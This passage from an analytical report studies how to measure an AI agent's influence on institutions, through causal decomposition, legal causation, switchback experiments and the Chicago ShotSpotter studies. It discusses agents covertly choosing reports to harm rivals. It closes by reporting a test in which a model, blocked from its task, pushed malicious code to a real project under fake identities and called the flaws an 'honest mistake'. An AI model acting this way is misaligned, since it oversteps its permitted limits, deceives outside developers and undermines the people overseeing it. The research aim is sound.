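Here *τ* is the record of what happened, *τ*(*Y*) is the actual outcome, and *Y*<sub>a</sub> is the outcome if the AI had recommended *a*. A large effect does not prove that *a* was the better treatment, because recommending *a* might have helped only by prompting the clinician to step in.

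The agent-specific effect separates these possibilities by comparing three versions of events. Applied to the city, with an agent that sent an alarming report when it could have sent a plain one, they would be:

1. The agent sends the plain report, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The agent sends the alarming report, as it really did.
3. The agent sends the alarming report, but the clerk acts as in version 1 while everyone else acts as in version 2.

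The difference between the outcomes of versions 3 and 2 is the effect that passes through the clerk. A report has no effect until a person or program reads it, so the method would mainly help divide that effect among the triage software, the clerk and the inspector.

In the sepsis simulation, much of an action's effect often passed through someone else. At one setting, where the clinician trusted the AI fairly often, the researchers looked at alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. In close to 40% of these cases, the effect through the clinician alone was more than 75 points.

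Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, went on to divide the whole effect into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through changes in the situation, such as the patient's condition or, in the city, the length of the queue. In one simulated case where treatment failed, a different choice by the clinician would have given the patient an 82% chance of a successful outcome. About 46% of that effect came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and about 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

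The researchers used the Shapley value to divide the first part between the AI and the clinician. Adding their separate effects could give a sum that differed from the total by up to 95%. The clinician's share shrank as their trust in the AI grew, and reached zero when they never overrode it. By the same reasoning, a clerk who approved whatever the triage software ranked first would have no share of the effect, even if the clerk signed every decision.

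### The model that an investigator would need

These calculations need a model of the whole institution, including how likely each person or program is to make each choice in each situation, how those choices change the queue, and what else arrived that week. Small mistakes in the model may not matter much. In a simpler simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues still got reasonable estimates when their figures for how often each decision-maker acted at random were off by up to five percentage points.

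Even perfect statistics may not settle what would have happened in one case. Take the city that draws 40 inspections at random from 125 reports, 25 of them from an agent. A resident's report about a bakery was not drawn. Its chance was 32%, and without the agent's reports it would have been 40%. The probability that the agent cost the bakery its inspection depends on how the software makes the draw:

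- If it gives every report a random number on arrival and the city visits the 40 lowest, removing the agent's reports moves the others up. The probability that the bakery would then have been inspected is about 12% (0.08/0.68).
- If it makes a completely new draw whenever the list changes, the probability is 40%.

Both programs would produce the same inspection rates every year. An investigator who did not know how the software works could conclude only that the probability is between 12% and 59%.

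More data of the same kind would not narrow that range, so researchers add an assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues use noise monotonicity, which roughly means that chance always pushes in the same direction. Under this assumption, a report drawn from the longer list would also be drawn from the shorter one, which gives the 12% answer. That answer is correct for the first program and wrong for the second. The assumption also requires an investigator to rank the possible choices in the right order. When Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately used wrong orders in their simulation, the errors could be large, although they were relatively small when the order was exactly reversed. They acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are "often violated in practice" and suggest calculating a range instead of a single figure.

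An outsider rarely has the information required to build such a model. The agent's operator can see what the agent sent, but usually not the other reports, the scoring rule or the number of inspectors on duty. The institution has more of this information but may never have recorded how its clerks choose between similar reports. An honest answer about a single outcome will often be a range, or a statement that the report was one of several that would have been enough to produce it.

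### Does a dispatcher's decision break the chain?

One might object that the agent causes nothing, because the dispatcher chose to send the car and could have refused. English criminal law partly supports this objection. WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) reports the House of Lords' ruling that someone who supplies an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter when the buyer, a "fully-informed and responsible adult", freely takes it and dies. The later person's act breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed.

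Prosecutors in a recent murder case argued that Benjamin Field had drunk whisky with Peter Farquhar while secretly intending him to die. Farquhar probably died from a combination of the whisky and a sedative. In 2021, judges held that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed, because he did not know of Field's intention. A new panel disagreed. According to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026), Field's secret intention did not change what Farquhar was choosing to do, so Farquhar's decision could still be free, deliberate and informed. The court quashed the conviction, ordered a retrial and allowed the prosecution to appeal to the Supreme Court.

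By analogy, a dispatcher who receives a true report might be fully informed even without knowing why the agent sent it, but one who receives a false report is not. The analogy is loose because Farquhar and the buyer in *Kennedy* were deciding about their own bodies, whereas a dispatcher sends police or an ambulance to somebody else.

The law also has a doctrine of innocent agency, in which "agent" means a person whom somebody else uses. If a man tricks a courier into delivering poison, courts treat the man as the poisoner and the courier as his innocent agent. Swatting fits this pattern, since officers who storm a house because of an invented emergency don't know they are carrying out the caller's plan. If an AI system made the call, a court would have to consider the responsibility of the people or company behind it.

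The objection is weaker when the response is routine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act breaks the causal chain only if, among other conditions, the later person acts very culpably, for reasons the first person did not supply, and without being compelled by a legal duty. A dispatcher who sends an ambulance to a reported heart attack has done nothing wrong, acts because of the report, and may well have a duty to respond. The dispatch is also easy to foresee. If a service responds to 95% of such calls, a caller can rely on it almost as much as on a machine.

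The objection also confuses causation with blame. In a causal model, the dispatcher's decision is another variable between the report and the ambulance being sent. If the ambulance would not have been sent had either the report or the decision been absent, both are but-for causes. A court may have good reasons to hold only one person liable, but an operator tracking its agent's effects should still count the ambulance being sent as one of them.

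The dispatcher's freedom matters more when staff investigate for themselves. If a court closes a factory after hearing both sides, the original complaint may be a but-for cause of the hearing, but the ruling also depends on evidence that the complaint's sender did not control. The complaint explains why the court looked at that factory, but it explains much less of what the court decided.

### How people assign causality between humans and AI

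Legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense, so it matters how ordinary people judge a causal chain that includes both a human and an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this in five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. The first study had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read a fictional story about a theft from hundreds of bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome, and estimated how likely the theft would have been without that party.

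The second and third studies varied who gave the instruction and who chose to hack the bank. The table gives the average causality ratings.

| Scenario | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks the AI for money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells the human to hack the bank, and they do | 83 | 57 |
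| AI asks the human for money, and they choose hacking | 92 | 25 |

When one party gave the other only a harmless goal, participants saw whichever party chose the crime as the main cause. When one party told the other to commit the crime, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as having less autonomy, so a human seems freer to refuse an order.

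The last row is closest to the dispatcher's case, since an AI prompts a human who then decides what to do. Participants gave the AI a causality rating of only 25, but rated the likelihood of the theft without it at 46 out of 100. So they thought the AI's request had made a difference, but were reluctant to call it much of a cause.

This result may overstate how readily people would excuse an agent that sent a false report. The human in the story knowingly robbed a bank, while a dispatcher who believes a false report has done nothing wrong. None of the five studies included a person who followed an ordinary procedure in good faith. The studies also used a single kind of crime, and participants gave opinions about a story rather than deciding a real case.

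The last two studies added more parties. When the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI that chose to hack the bank. The user's rating fell, but the AI's hardly changed. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The rating of the user who only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user did the same thing as before.

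A report to a public body may pass through intake software, a clerk, a dispatcher and a crew. If the same pattern holds there, people will blame the sender less when an account of the incident describes more of these steps, even if nothing would have happened without the report.

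## How can an agent's influence be measured across many cases?

Even when nobody can tell whether one report caused one inspection, repeated cases can show what an agent's reports do on average. The average effect is the mean difference between what happens to a set of cases when the agent is active and what would happen to the same cases without it:

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

*Y*(1) is a case's outcome with the agent, and *Y*(0) is its outcome without the agent. Nobody can observe both for the same case, so researchers have to estimate the missing one from other cases.

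An agent's average effect depends on whose outcomes are counted, so anyone measuring its influence has to choose the group first. In the example of the city with 40 random inspections, an agent's 25 reports lower the chance of inspection for each of the 100 ordinary reports from 40% to 32%, an effect of −8 percentage points. They raise the chance for the company's 25 premises from zero to 32%, if nobody else would have reported them. Across all 125 sites the average effect is zero, because the eight visits gained cancel the eight lost.

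### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

The simplest test compares the city's inspection rate before and after the agent started, but it also picks up changes the agent didn't cause. Suppose the city inspects 40 sites a week, and the agent starts in the week of a storm, when ordinary reports rise from 100 to 150. The agent's 25 reports bring the total to 175, so the inspection rate falls from 40% to 23%. The storm alone would have cut the rate to 27%, so the agent accounts for only about four of the 17 points.

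The error can also hide an effect. If the city hires more inspectors in the week the agent starts, it might make 50 visits instead of 40. It would then inspect 50 of 125 sites, or 40%, the same rate as before. Without the agent, the rate would have been 50%.

Such coincidences are likely because people don't start using agents at random times. A bad fire might prompt one resident to start using an agent and many others to send reports of their own.

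### Interference between cases

Comparing the agent's reports with everyone else's in the same week avoids these problems, since both groups face the same weather and inspectors. But in the city example, the city inspects 32% of each group's reports, so the comparison shows no effect even though the agent has moved eight inspections.

The comparison fails because the agent has also changed the outcomes of the group meant to show what happens without it. Statisticians call it interference when an action on one case affects the outcome of another. The right comparison is between ordinary reports in periods with the agent (32%) and in periods without it (40%).

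Interference can also exaggerate a gain. When triage software was 60% more likely to pick each of the agent's 20 reports than each of the other 80, the city inspected about 57% of the agent's reports and 36% of the rest, a gap of 21 points. If the software had been equally likely to pick any report, both rates would have been 40%. So the agent's reports gained only 17 points, and the other four points of the gap came from the lower inspection rate for everyone else's reports.

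### Holding back or delaying reports at random

An operator can test its own agent with a holdout, a randomly chosn set of cases from which it withholds the agent's influence. Suppose the agent drafts 25 reports a week and the operator holds back five. The city then has 120 reports and inspects a third of them. After four weeks it will have visited about 27 of the 80 sites the agent reported, and none of the 20 held-back sites unless somebody else reported them. If neighbours reported some of the held-back sites, the difference in inspection rates correctly shrinks, because those visits would have happened without the agent.

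The operator controls what its agent sends, but it must learn what the institution did from public inspection records or from the institution itself. The institution could run a similar test by moving randomly chosen agent reports to the back of the queue, if it can tell which reports come from agents and the law allows it to treat them differently.

Using a holdout means assuming that withholding one report doesn't change what happens to the others. In the city, holding back five reports raises everyone else's chance only from 32% to 33%, so the error is small. The error would be much larger if the city visited a site only after two reports and the agent had sent both. The test also measures only what the agent gains for its own sites. It doesn't measure how far the agent's reports displace ordinary ones, because every ordinary report still competes with the 20 that the agent did send.

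A milder version is to delay reports at random. The operator sends some reports at once and others two weeks later, then compares what happened at the two groups of sites during those two weeks. The city eventually receives every report, but the test can't detect effects that take longer than the delay to appear.

A two-week delay is long for a blocked fire exit, and in emergency work even a minute can matter. An operator shouldn't withhold or delay a true report of someone in immediate danger to measure its agent's influence. It could instead replay closed cases through a copy of the triage software, which would show how the ranking changed but not how dispatchers and crews would have responded.

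### Switching the agent on and off

The operator can measure displacement by turning the whole agent on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others, then comparing what happens to ordinary reports. Researchers call this a switchback experiment. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the design to early agricultural trials. If agents identified themselves, the receiving institution could also run one by accepting their reports only in certain weeks.

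Switching avoids the problem of interference within a week because the agent is either on or off for the whole queue. Its weakness is carryover, where the effect of one period continues into the next. If the city put undrawn reports into the following week's draw, most of the agent's 25 reports would still be competing in the first week after it stopped. The "off" weeks would then look too much like the "on" weeks, and the test would understate the effect.

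In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) calculated how carryover affects error in systems where the influence of past conditions fades at a steady rate. In a standard design, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving it takes an experiment eight times as long. Without carryover, four times as long would be enough. Discarding the data from a burn-in period just after each switch removes nearly all of this disadvantage. In the city, that might mean running the agent for three weeks and discarding the first week's data, then doing the same with the agent turned off.

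Longer periods leave more time for carryover to fade, but fewer periods to compare. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024), which uses ride-hailing as its motivating example, found in simulations that frequent switching produced much more bias than daily switching when carryover was strong. It recommends switching every period when carryover is weak and random disturbances tend to last.

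The researcher may not know how long carryover lasts. The tests in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) can show that it lasts at least a certain time, but not that it has stopped, so the researcher has to set an upper limit in advance, based on knowledge of the institution. The method also assumes that nobody acts in anticipation of a switch, but residents who knew the agent would be off next week might save their reports until then.

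Some carryover never fades. In the urn model of predictive policing, for example, a few early reports had a lasting effect on patrols. If an agent had a similarly lasting effect in its first "on" week, later weeks would look much the same whether it was on or off, and the experiment would not detect its influence.

Switching an agent on and off raises ethical problems for emergency services. Turning off an agent that reports real heart attacks could lead to deaths, and turning one on could divert ambulances from other patients. A service could reasonably pause an agent it already suspected of doing harm and compare the periods with and without it, but it shouldn't turn a useful one off and on to collect data.

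### How many reports a test needs

Suppose the city wants to tell an inspection rate of 40% from one of 32%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). If reports are independent, the number of ordinary reports it needs in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

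The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.40 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.32, *n* is about 560. At 100 ordinary reports a week, collecting enough reports takes six weeks with the agent and six without it.

The number rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. An agent that files seven reports is almost guaranteed one visit, but it lowers everyone else's chance of a visit only to 37.4%. Differences in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. If one inspection in 40 ends with the city closing the premises, 1% of ordinary reports lead to a closure when the agent files nothing, and 0.8% do when it files 25 reports.

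| Change to detect | Without the agent | With the agent | Ordinary reports needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, 25 added reports | 40% | 32% | 560 |
| Inspections, 7 added reports | 40% | 37.4% | 5,400 |
| Closures, 25 added reports | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

The test with seven reports would take about two years, and the test for closures would take more than 13 years. The agent has the same proportional effect on closures as on inspections, but closures are so rare that the effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

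These figures assume that the reports' outcomes are independent, but they aren't when reports share a queue. If 40 visits are available, each visit to one report leaves one fewer for the others. In the simplified city, this makes the test easier. Exactly 40 of the 100 ordinary reports get a visit every week without the agent. With it, the number is usually within about two of 32, so the difference would be clear after a week or two.

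In a real city, dependence between reports is more likely to make the test harder. The same storm, public holiday or sick inspector can affect all of one week's reports, so 100 reports from one week provide much less information than 100 from different weeks. Counting each week as a single observation is safer. If the weekly inspection rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the city needs about 25 weeks in each condition, or nearly a year in total.

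Experimenters can save time by switching in several places at once. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends combining results from several units to gain precision, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops schedules that balance the units while allowing for carryover. For inspections, the units could be districts, but only if each has its own inspectors. If districts share inspectors, an agent active in one district will draw visits away from another.

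### Difference-in-differences and the Chicago gunshot alerts

When nobody has run an experiment, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place where an event occurred with the change over the same period in a place where it didn't. Anyone with records from both places can do this, including outsiders. The method assumes that the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that the event did not affect the comparison place. Because it uses past events, it doesn't delay anyone's emergency call. It would be unethical to create such an event just to study the result, for instance by withdrawing a service from one district.

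In Chicago, automated reports of gunfire compete with other people's emergencies for police. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, detects gunfire using microphones on streetlights and buildings. Software locates the sound, a person reviews the recording, and dispatchers send officers even if nobody has called 911. The alerts come from sensors the city paid for, not from an agent pursuing a goal, but they are legitimate inputs to a shared queue.

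Chicago turned ShotSpotter off in September 2024. *Chicago After Shotspotter*, the UChicago Justice Project's map of the results, reports as its headline figure that police then reached the most serious non-gunshot emergencies an average of 4.2 minutes faster in beats (small patrol areas) that had had sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that this figure compares summer with winter, and that response times also improved by 2.04 minutes in beats without sensors. Subtracting that improvement leaves about 2.2 minutes. The project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which removes the seasonal problem. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in beats that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, so the apparent effect is about 1.3 minutes, less than a third of the headline figure.

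SoundThinking adds that the beats with sensors had far more crime than the others. The method allows places to start at different levels, but such a gap makes different trends more likely. The company's monthly breakdown shows large differences only from December, three months after the shutdown. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that Robert Vargas, the sociologist behind the map, has said it was not meant to "establish definitive causation".

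Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, instead studied the system's introduction. For 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, they found that the time until dispatchers sent officers rose by 22%, the time until officers arrived rose by 13%, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

According to a 2024 draft of the paper, 12 of Chicago's 22 police districts received the system at different times between January 2017 and May 2018. Using calls from 2016 to 2022, Topper and Ferrazares compared how response times changed in districts that got the system with how they changed in districts that didn't have it yet or never got it. They adjusted for the district, date, hour and type of call. They concentrated on Priority 1 calls, which involve an imminent threat of death or of serious injury or damage. On average, dispatchers took about five minutes to send an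 officer to such a call, and the officer arrived about 13 minutes after the call began. They estimated that the system delayed dispatch by roughly one minute and arrival by roughly two.

The draft also contains good evidence that the alerts caused the delays by using up officers' time. Chicago gave every alert Priority 1 status, so alerts drew on the same officers as the most urgent calls. There were about 70 alerts a day, and each occupied an average of more than three officers for around 20 minutes on the scene, which adds up to about 75 officer-hours a day. Dispatch slowed by 27% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual and by 14% on days when it had more. Arrivals were nearly three minutes later on the 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. shift and hardly later on the day shift, when there were fewer alerts.

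Within districts that had the system, each extra alert in a day was associated with about six seconds of added dispatch delay. A typical district had six alerts a day, which corresponds to about 36 seconds, a little over half of the overall delay. Both estimates show longer delays, but the number of alerts doesn't explain the full increase.

Topper and Ferrazares also tested for interference between districts and found no sign of slower responses in districts next to those with the system, probably because dispatchers rarely send officers across district lines. Whole districts are therefore a sensible unit of comparison. Comparing individual calls within a district would have repeated the mistake in the city example, because all callers in a district wait for the same officers.

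About 45% of arrival times in the study were missing, probably because officers failed to report them. Arrival times are still often missing. Investigative Project on Race and Equity's *Chicago's 911 system is missing critical data on police response times* found none for three in ten calls in 2026. The study's dispatch result is firmer, since no dispatch times were missing. The average gap between the opening of new police intelligence centres and the introduction of ShotSpotter was only 73 days, but adjusting for the centres changed the estimates little. When Topper and Ferrazares left out the districts that never got ShotSpotter, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to rule out chance.

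SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the general charge that ShotSpotter slows 911 responses. It argues that the alerts reveal gunfire nobody had reported, that dispatchers rightly put such emergencies ahead of less serious calls, and that police reach gunfire faster. Independent evidence supports the last point. In a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes more in the covered area than in the rest of the city, according to *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024).

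But police can reach gunfire faster while reaching other emergencies more slowly. SoundThinking itself says the alerts increase demand for officers. Its point about less serious calls doesn't explain the Chicago result either, because the delays affected calls with the same priority as the alerts.

It is much harder to measure whether the system saves lives. *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing* (Chau, Cook and colleagues, 2026) compared shootings on either side of the borders between Chicago districts with and without ShotSpotter. The data covered more than 41,000 victims over nearly 15 years, according to *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026). Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference of about 49 lives a year, but this could have been due to chance. Standard methods would need about 87 years of data to settle the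 question.

Chau and colleagues argue that a city can still make a reasonable decision. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million. The researchers put the probability that the benefits exceeded the costs at between 70% and 99.6%, depending on assumptions about whether the system caused more shootings. An institution that suspects an agent of causing rare but serious harm could reason the same way, but would also need to count the losses to other people.

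The Chicago evidence also shows why a randomised trial on urgent calls would be hard to justify. After the system was introduced, police arrived at medical emergencies 69 seconds later than before, and ambulance crews may have to wait for police if a scene is unsafe. Topper and Ferrazares cite research in which each extra minute of response time raised mortality by 8% to 17%. A trial limited to calls that can safely wait would be easier to defend, but it could still cause harm because the same officers also answer urgent calls.

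### Random assignment of cases to handlers

Some institutions give each new case to the next staff member in line, which is close to random. Researchers can use this to measure the later effects of a triage decision. Suppose clerk A passes 50% of reports to inspectors and clerk B passes 30%. A year later, the city has fined 8% of the sites in A's reports and 6% of those in B's. Passing on an extra 20% of reports produced fines at an extra 2% of sites, so passing on a borderline report raised the chance of a fine by 2/20, or 10 percentage points.

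That measures the effect of the clerk's decision, so to measure the agent's effect, researchers also need to know how much its report changed that decision. If the agent's wording makes a clerk seven percentage points more likely to pass on a borderline report, that wording adds about 0.7 points to the chance of a fine. An institution could test the wording by randomly giving clerks either the original report or a plain summary of the same facts.

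Only the institution can assign the cases, though outside researchers could analyse its records. The calculation assumes that the clerks receive similar cases, that A would pass on every report that B would, and that the clerk affects fines only by passing reports on. It also assumes that inspectors have time for the extra reports. If they don't, the extra reports from A take up visits that B's reports would have received, which is interference again.

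Studying which dispatcher happened to take which past emergency call does no harm, but deliberately sending calls to a dispatcher known to be slow would do harm, and a summary that omitted a detail a patient's life depended on might too.

### Why logs alone give the wrong credit

Counting successes in an operator's logs is not a reliable substitute for an experiment, because the count can include actions that would have happened without the agent. Suppose the city acted on 90 of the agent's 100 reports. If the agent had picked the most obviously dangerous buildings, the city might have acted on 80 of them anyway, in which case the reports led to only 10 additional actions.

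Advertisers face the same problem and have much better data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, examined 663 large Facebook experiments that randomised who could see an advertisement, and so measured how much each advertisement increased responses such as purchases. They then tried to estimate the same effects without the randomisation, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user to adjust for differences between people who saw the advertisement and people who didn't.

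The adjusted estimates were far off. For outcomes closest to a purchase, the typical experiment found a 6% increase, while non-experimental estimates were typically off by 62 percentage points. For the earliest signs of interest, the typical increase was 28% and the typical error was 115 points. Facebook's software chooses who sees each advertisement through a complex and changing process, and adjusting for even 5,000 characteristics was not enough to correct for that choice.

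Gordon and colleagues conclude that such methods may not work until platforms record details of the automated auction that decides which advertisement a person sees. For an agent's reports, the equivalent details would be the state of the queue and the scores of the competing items when the institution made its choice, neither of which is in the agent's own log. Randomised tests can also need very large samples. The 15 earlier Facebook trials that Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) described each had between 2 million and 150 million users, and few complaint channels receive close to that many reports.

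### Performative power

The methods above estimate what an agent did. A regulator might also want to know how much an agent could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this kind for digital platforms. It measures how far a firm can change the behaviour of the people who use its service, and unlike market share, it doesn't require anyone to define the market precisely. For a set of participants *U* and a set of possible actions *F*, it is

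*P* = max<sub>f∈F</sub> (1/|*U*|) Σ<sub>u∈U</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>f</sub>(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is the current data describing participant *u*, *z*<sub>f</sub>(*u*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and dist is a chosen measure of the distance between them. The formula gives the average size of the change under the action that would change participants most. *Performative Prediction* uses the example of a traffic app, whose power is how much it can alter traffic by changing its published predictions.

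To adapt this to the city, let *U* be the 125 sites in the reports and let *z*(*u*) be the chance that the city inspects site *u*. If the agent's only available action is to send its 25 reports, sending them changes the chance by 0.08 for each of 100 sites and by 0.32 for each of the other 25. The average size of the change is (100 × 0.08 + 25 × 0.32)/125, or about 0.13. The average effect across the same sites was zero because gains and losses cancelled, but distances are never negative, so gains and losses both add to this average.

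The result depends heavily on who counts as a participant. Averaged over 10,000 premises in the city, the same 25 reports give a power of 0.0016. A regulator comparing agents would have to fix the population in advance. Otherwise, an operator could make its agent look harmless by choosing a large population.

The set of actions is harder to define. A platform's options might be a list of possible rankings or prices, whereas an agent can write almost anything to almost anyone. A workable measure would limit the set, for instance to at most 50 true reports a week through one channel. Somebody would then have to estimate the institution's response to each action, ideally by switching the agent on and off. *Performative Prediction* notes that the measure can also describe the effect of past conduct. That requires estimating the response to only one action, so it would be a more realistic place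 to start.

Agents also differ from platforms because thousands of them may run on the same company's software. Each user's agent might have almost no power over the city, but the company could have a great deal if changing its default settings led all of them to start filing reports. The calculation would therefore have to count the company's settings as actions, along with what each agent sends.

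## How can sought influence be told from accidental influence?

An experiment can show that an agent's reports moved eight inspections a week without showing whether the agent was trying to move them. For example, an agent might file a true report of a blocked fire exit at a warehouse for at least three reasons. Its operator may have told it to practise on web forms, and it used the first hazard it came across, in which case any inspection is a by-product. A user may have seen the exit and asked the agent to report it, which makes the report a requested service. Or a user who runs a competing warehouse may have asked only for more customers, and the agent worked out that an inspection would make the rival lose some business. In that case the agent itself chose the report as a means to an end.

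As with the Philadelphia tip, the reasons matter mainly to the operator, who has to decide what to change. A clearer instruction, or a practice site cut off from the internet, would probably stop reports sent as a by-product. When a user asks for the report, the user is responsible for sending it, and the agent mainly has to get the facts right. An agent that chose the inspectorate as a tool is harder to correct, because it may write to the fire service or a newspaper if the operator blocks the city's form. The operator may have to retrain it or restrict whom it can contact.

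### Changing the consequences

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the agent would still file the report if it knew the report could not affect the warehouse. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a mouse on an icy floor steps towards the cheese. If the ice usually made the mouse slide the opposite way, a mouse that wanted the cheese would learn to step away from the cheese.

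The method uses a causal model with two layers. One layer holds events, such as the report and the inspection. The other holds the rules behind the events, such as how the city chooses sites and how the agent decides what to send. An experimenter changes the city's rule and checks whether the agent's rule changes too. If it does, the agent's behaviour depends on how the city responds. The agent may be seeking only a later result, such as the rival's lost customers, so the experimenter also cuts the inspection off from all its effects. If the agent still adapts to the city's rule, it is seeking the inspection for its own sake.

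Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn the idea into a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent that follows policy π intends to influence an outcome *X* if some alternative policy π′ would have served it at least as well, had *X* turned out the same anyway:

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*<sub>X(π)</sub>]

*U* is what the agent is trying to maximise, and the subscript *X*(π) means that *X* takes the value it would have had under π, regardless of what the agent does.

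Suppose an inspection of the rival's warehouse is worth 10 points to the agent, filing a report loses it 1 point, and the report raises the chance of an inspection from zero to 32%. Filing brings 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 points on average and not filing brings none, so the agent files. If the warehouse had a 32% chance of inspection whether or not the agent filed, filing would still bring 2.2 points, but not filing would bring 3.2. The agent would then stop filing, so by this definition it intended the inspection. An agent practising on forms might instead get 5 points for a completed form and none for an inspection. It would file in both cases, so it did not intend the inspection.

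An agent can also have two reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the report also brings press coverage worth 3 points. If the experimenter fixes only the inspection, filing brings 5.2 points and not filing brings 3.2, so the agent still files and seems not to care about inspections. Ward and colleagues handle this by fixing more than one outcome at once. With both the inspection and the coverage fixed, not filing brings 6.2 points and filing brings 5.2, so the agent doesn't file. Both outcomes belong to the smallest set that changes the decision when fixed, so the agent intended both.

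Under this definition, an agent does not intend side effects that it foresees but does not need. The report may displace a bakery's inspection, but the agent would make the same decision if the bakery's outcome were held fixed, so it does not intend the loss. An operator who cares about displacement has to measure it separately. Intention is also independent of actual cause, since an agent can intend a visit that never happens.

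The requested report needs one more test, because the person who wants the result is the user.

| What changes | By-product of a task | Requested service | Means the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report cannot affect the warehouse | Still files | Tells the user, and files if they still want it | Does not file, and may try another route |
| The inspection will happen anyway | Still files | Tells the user, and files if they still want it | Does not file |
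| The operator or user withdraws the instruction to file | Stops | Stops | Still files, since nobody had asked for the report |

The middle column describes a well-behaved agent. A less careful one would file without telling the user, and then only withdrawing the request would distinguish the service from the by-product of a task somebody else set. An agent may also have mixed motives. It may file because its user asked but choose the most alarming wording because it expects that to work, so the tests should cover the wording and the choice of channel as well as the decision to send.

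### From influence to manipulation

Intent alone doesn't make influence a problem, since every complaint is an attempt to influence somebody. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that accounts of manipulation rely on four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent. The words "as if" let them judge a system's behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind.

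In the warehouse case, the agent has an incentive because its goal is to win customers, and closing a rival helps. It shows intent if it would drop the report once the report stopped serving that goal. The influence is covert if the clerk does not know that the agent passed over a dozen other blocked exits to report this one. Harm is the hardest to judge, because the rival loses business and the bakery loses its visit, but the warehouse's staff get a clear exit.

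Carroll and colleagues leave harm out of their definition of manipulation, so an agent that secretly exaggerates a real danger to bring inspectors sooner is manipulative even if it saves lives. That seems right for an institution that has to rely on the reports it receives. Covertness matters more in practice, because the agent can remove it. If the agent discloses in its report that it works for a competitor and chose this site from several, the clerk knows how to weigh the report. The agent is still trying to influence the city, but it is no longer manipulating it, as long as somebody reads the disclosure.

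### The Mythos 5 incident

The clearest example of an agent seeking to influence someone else's decision comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* records such actions in ten of 122 runs across all the models tested.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a small test network. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that faulty instructions prohibited the intended route, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules. After permitted methods failed, the model turned to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user.

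After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model created another fake identity to vouch for the code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The model also called the problems a reviewer had found an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainers never approved the code, and the run ended only when the model used up its text budget. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

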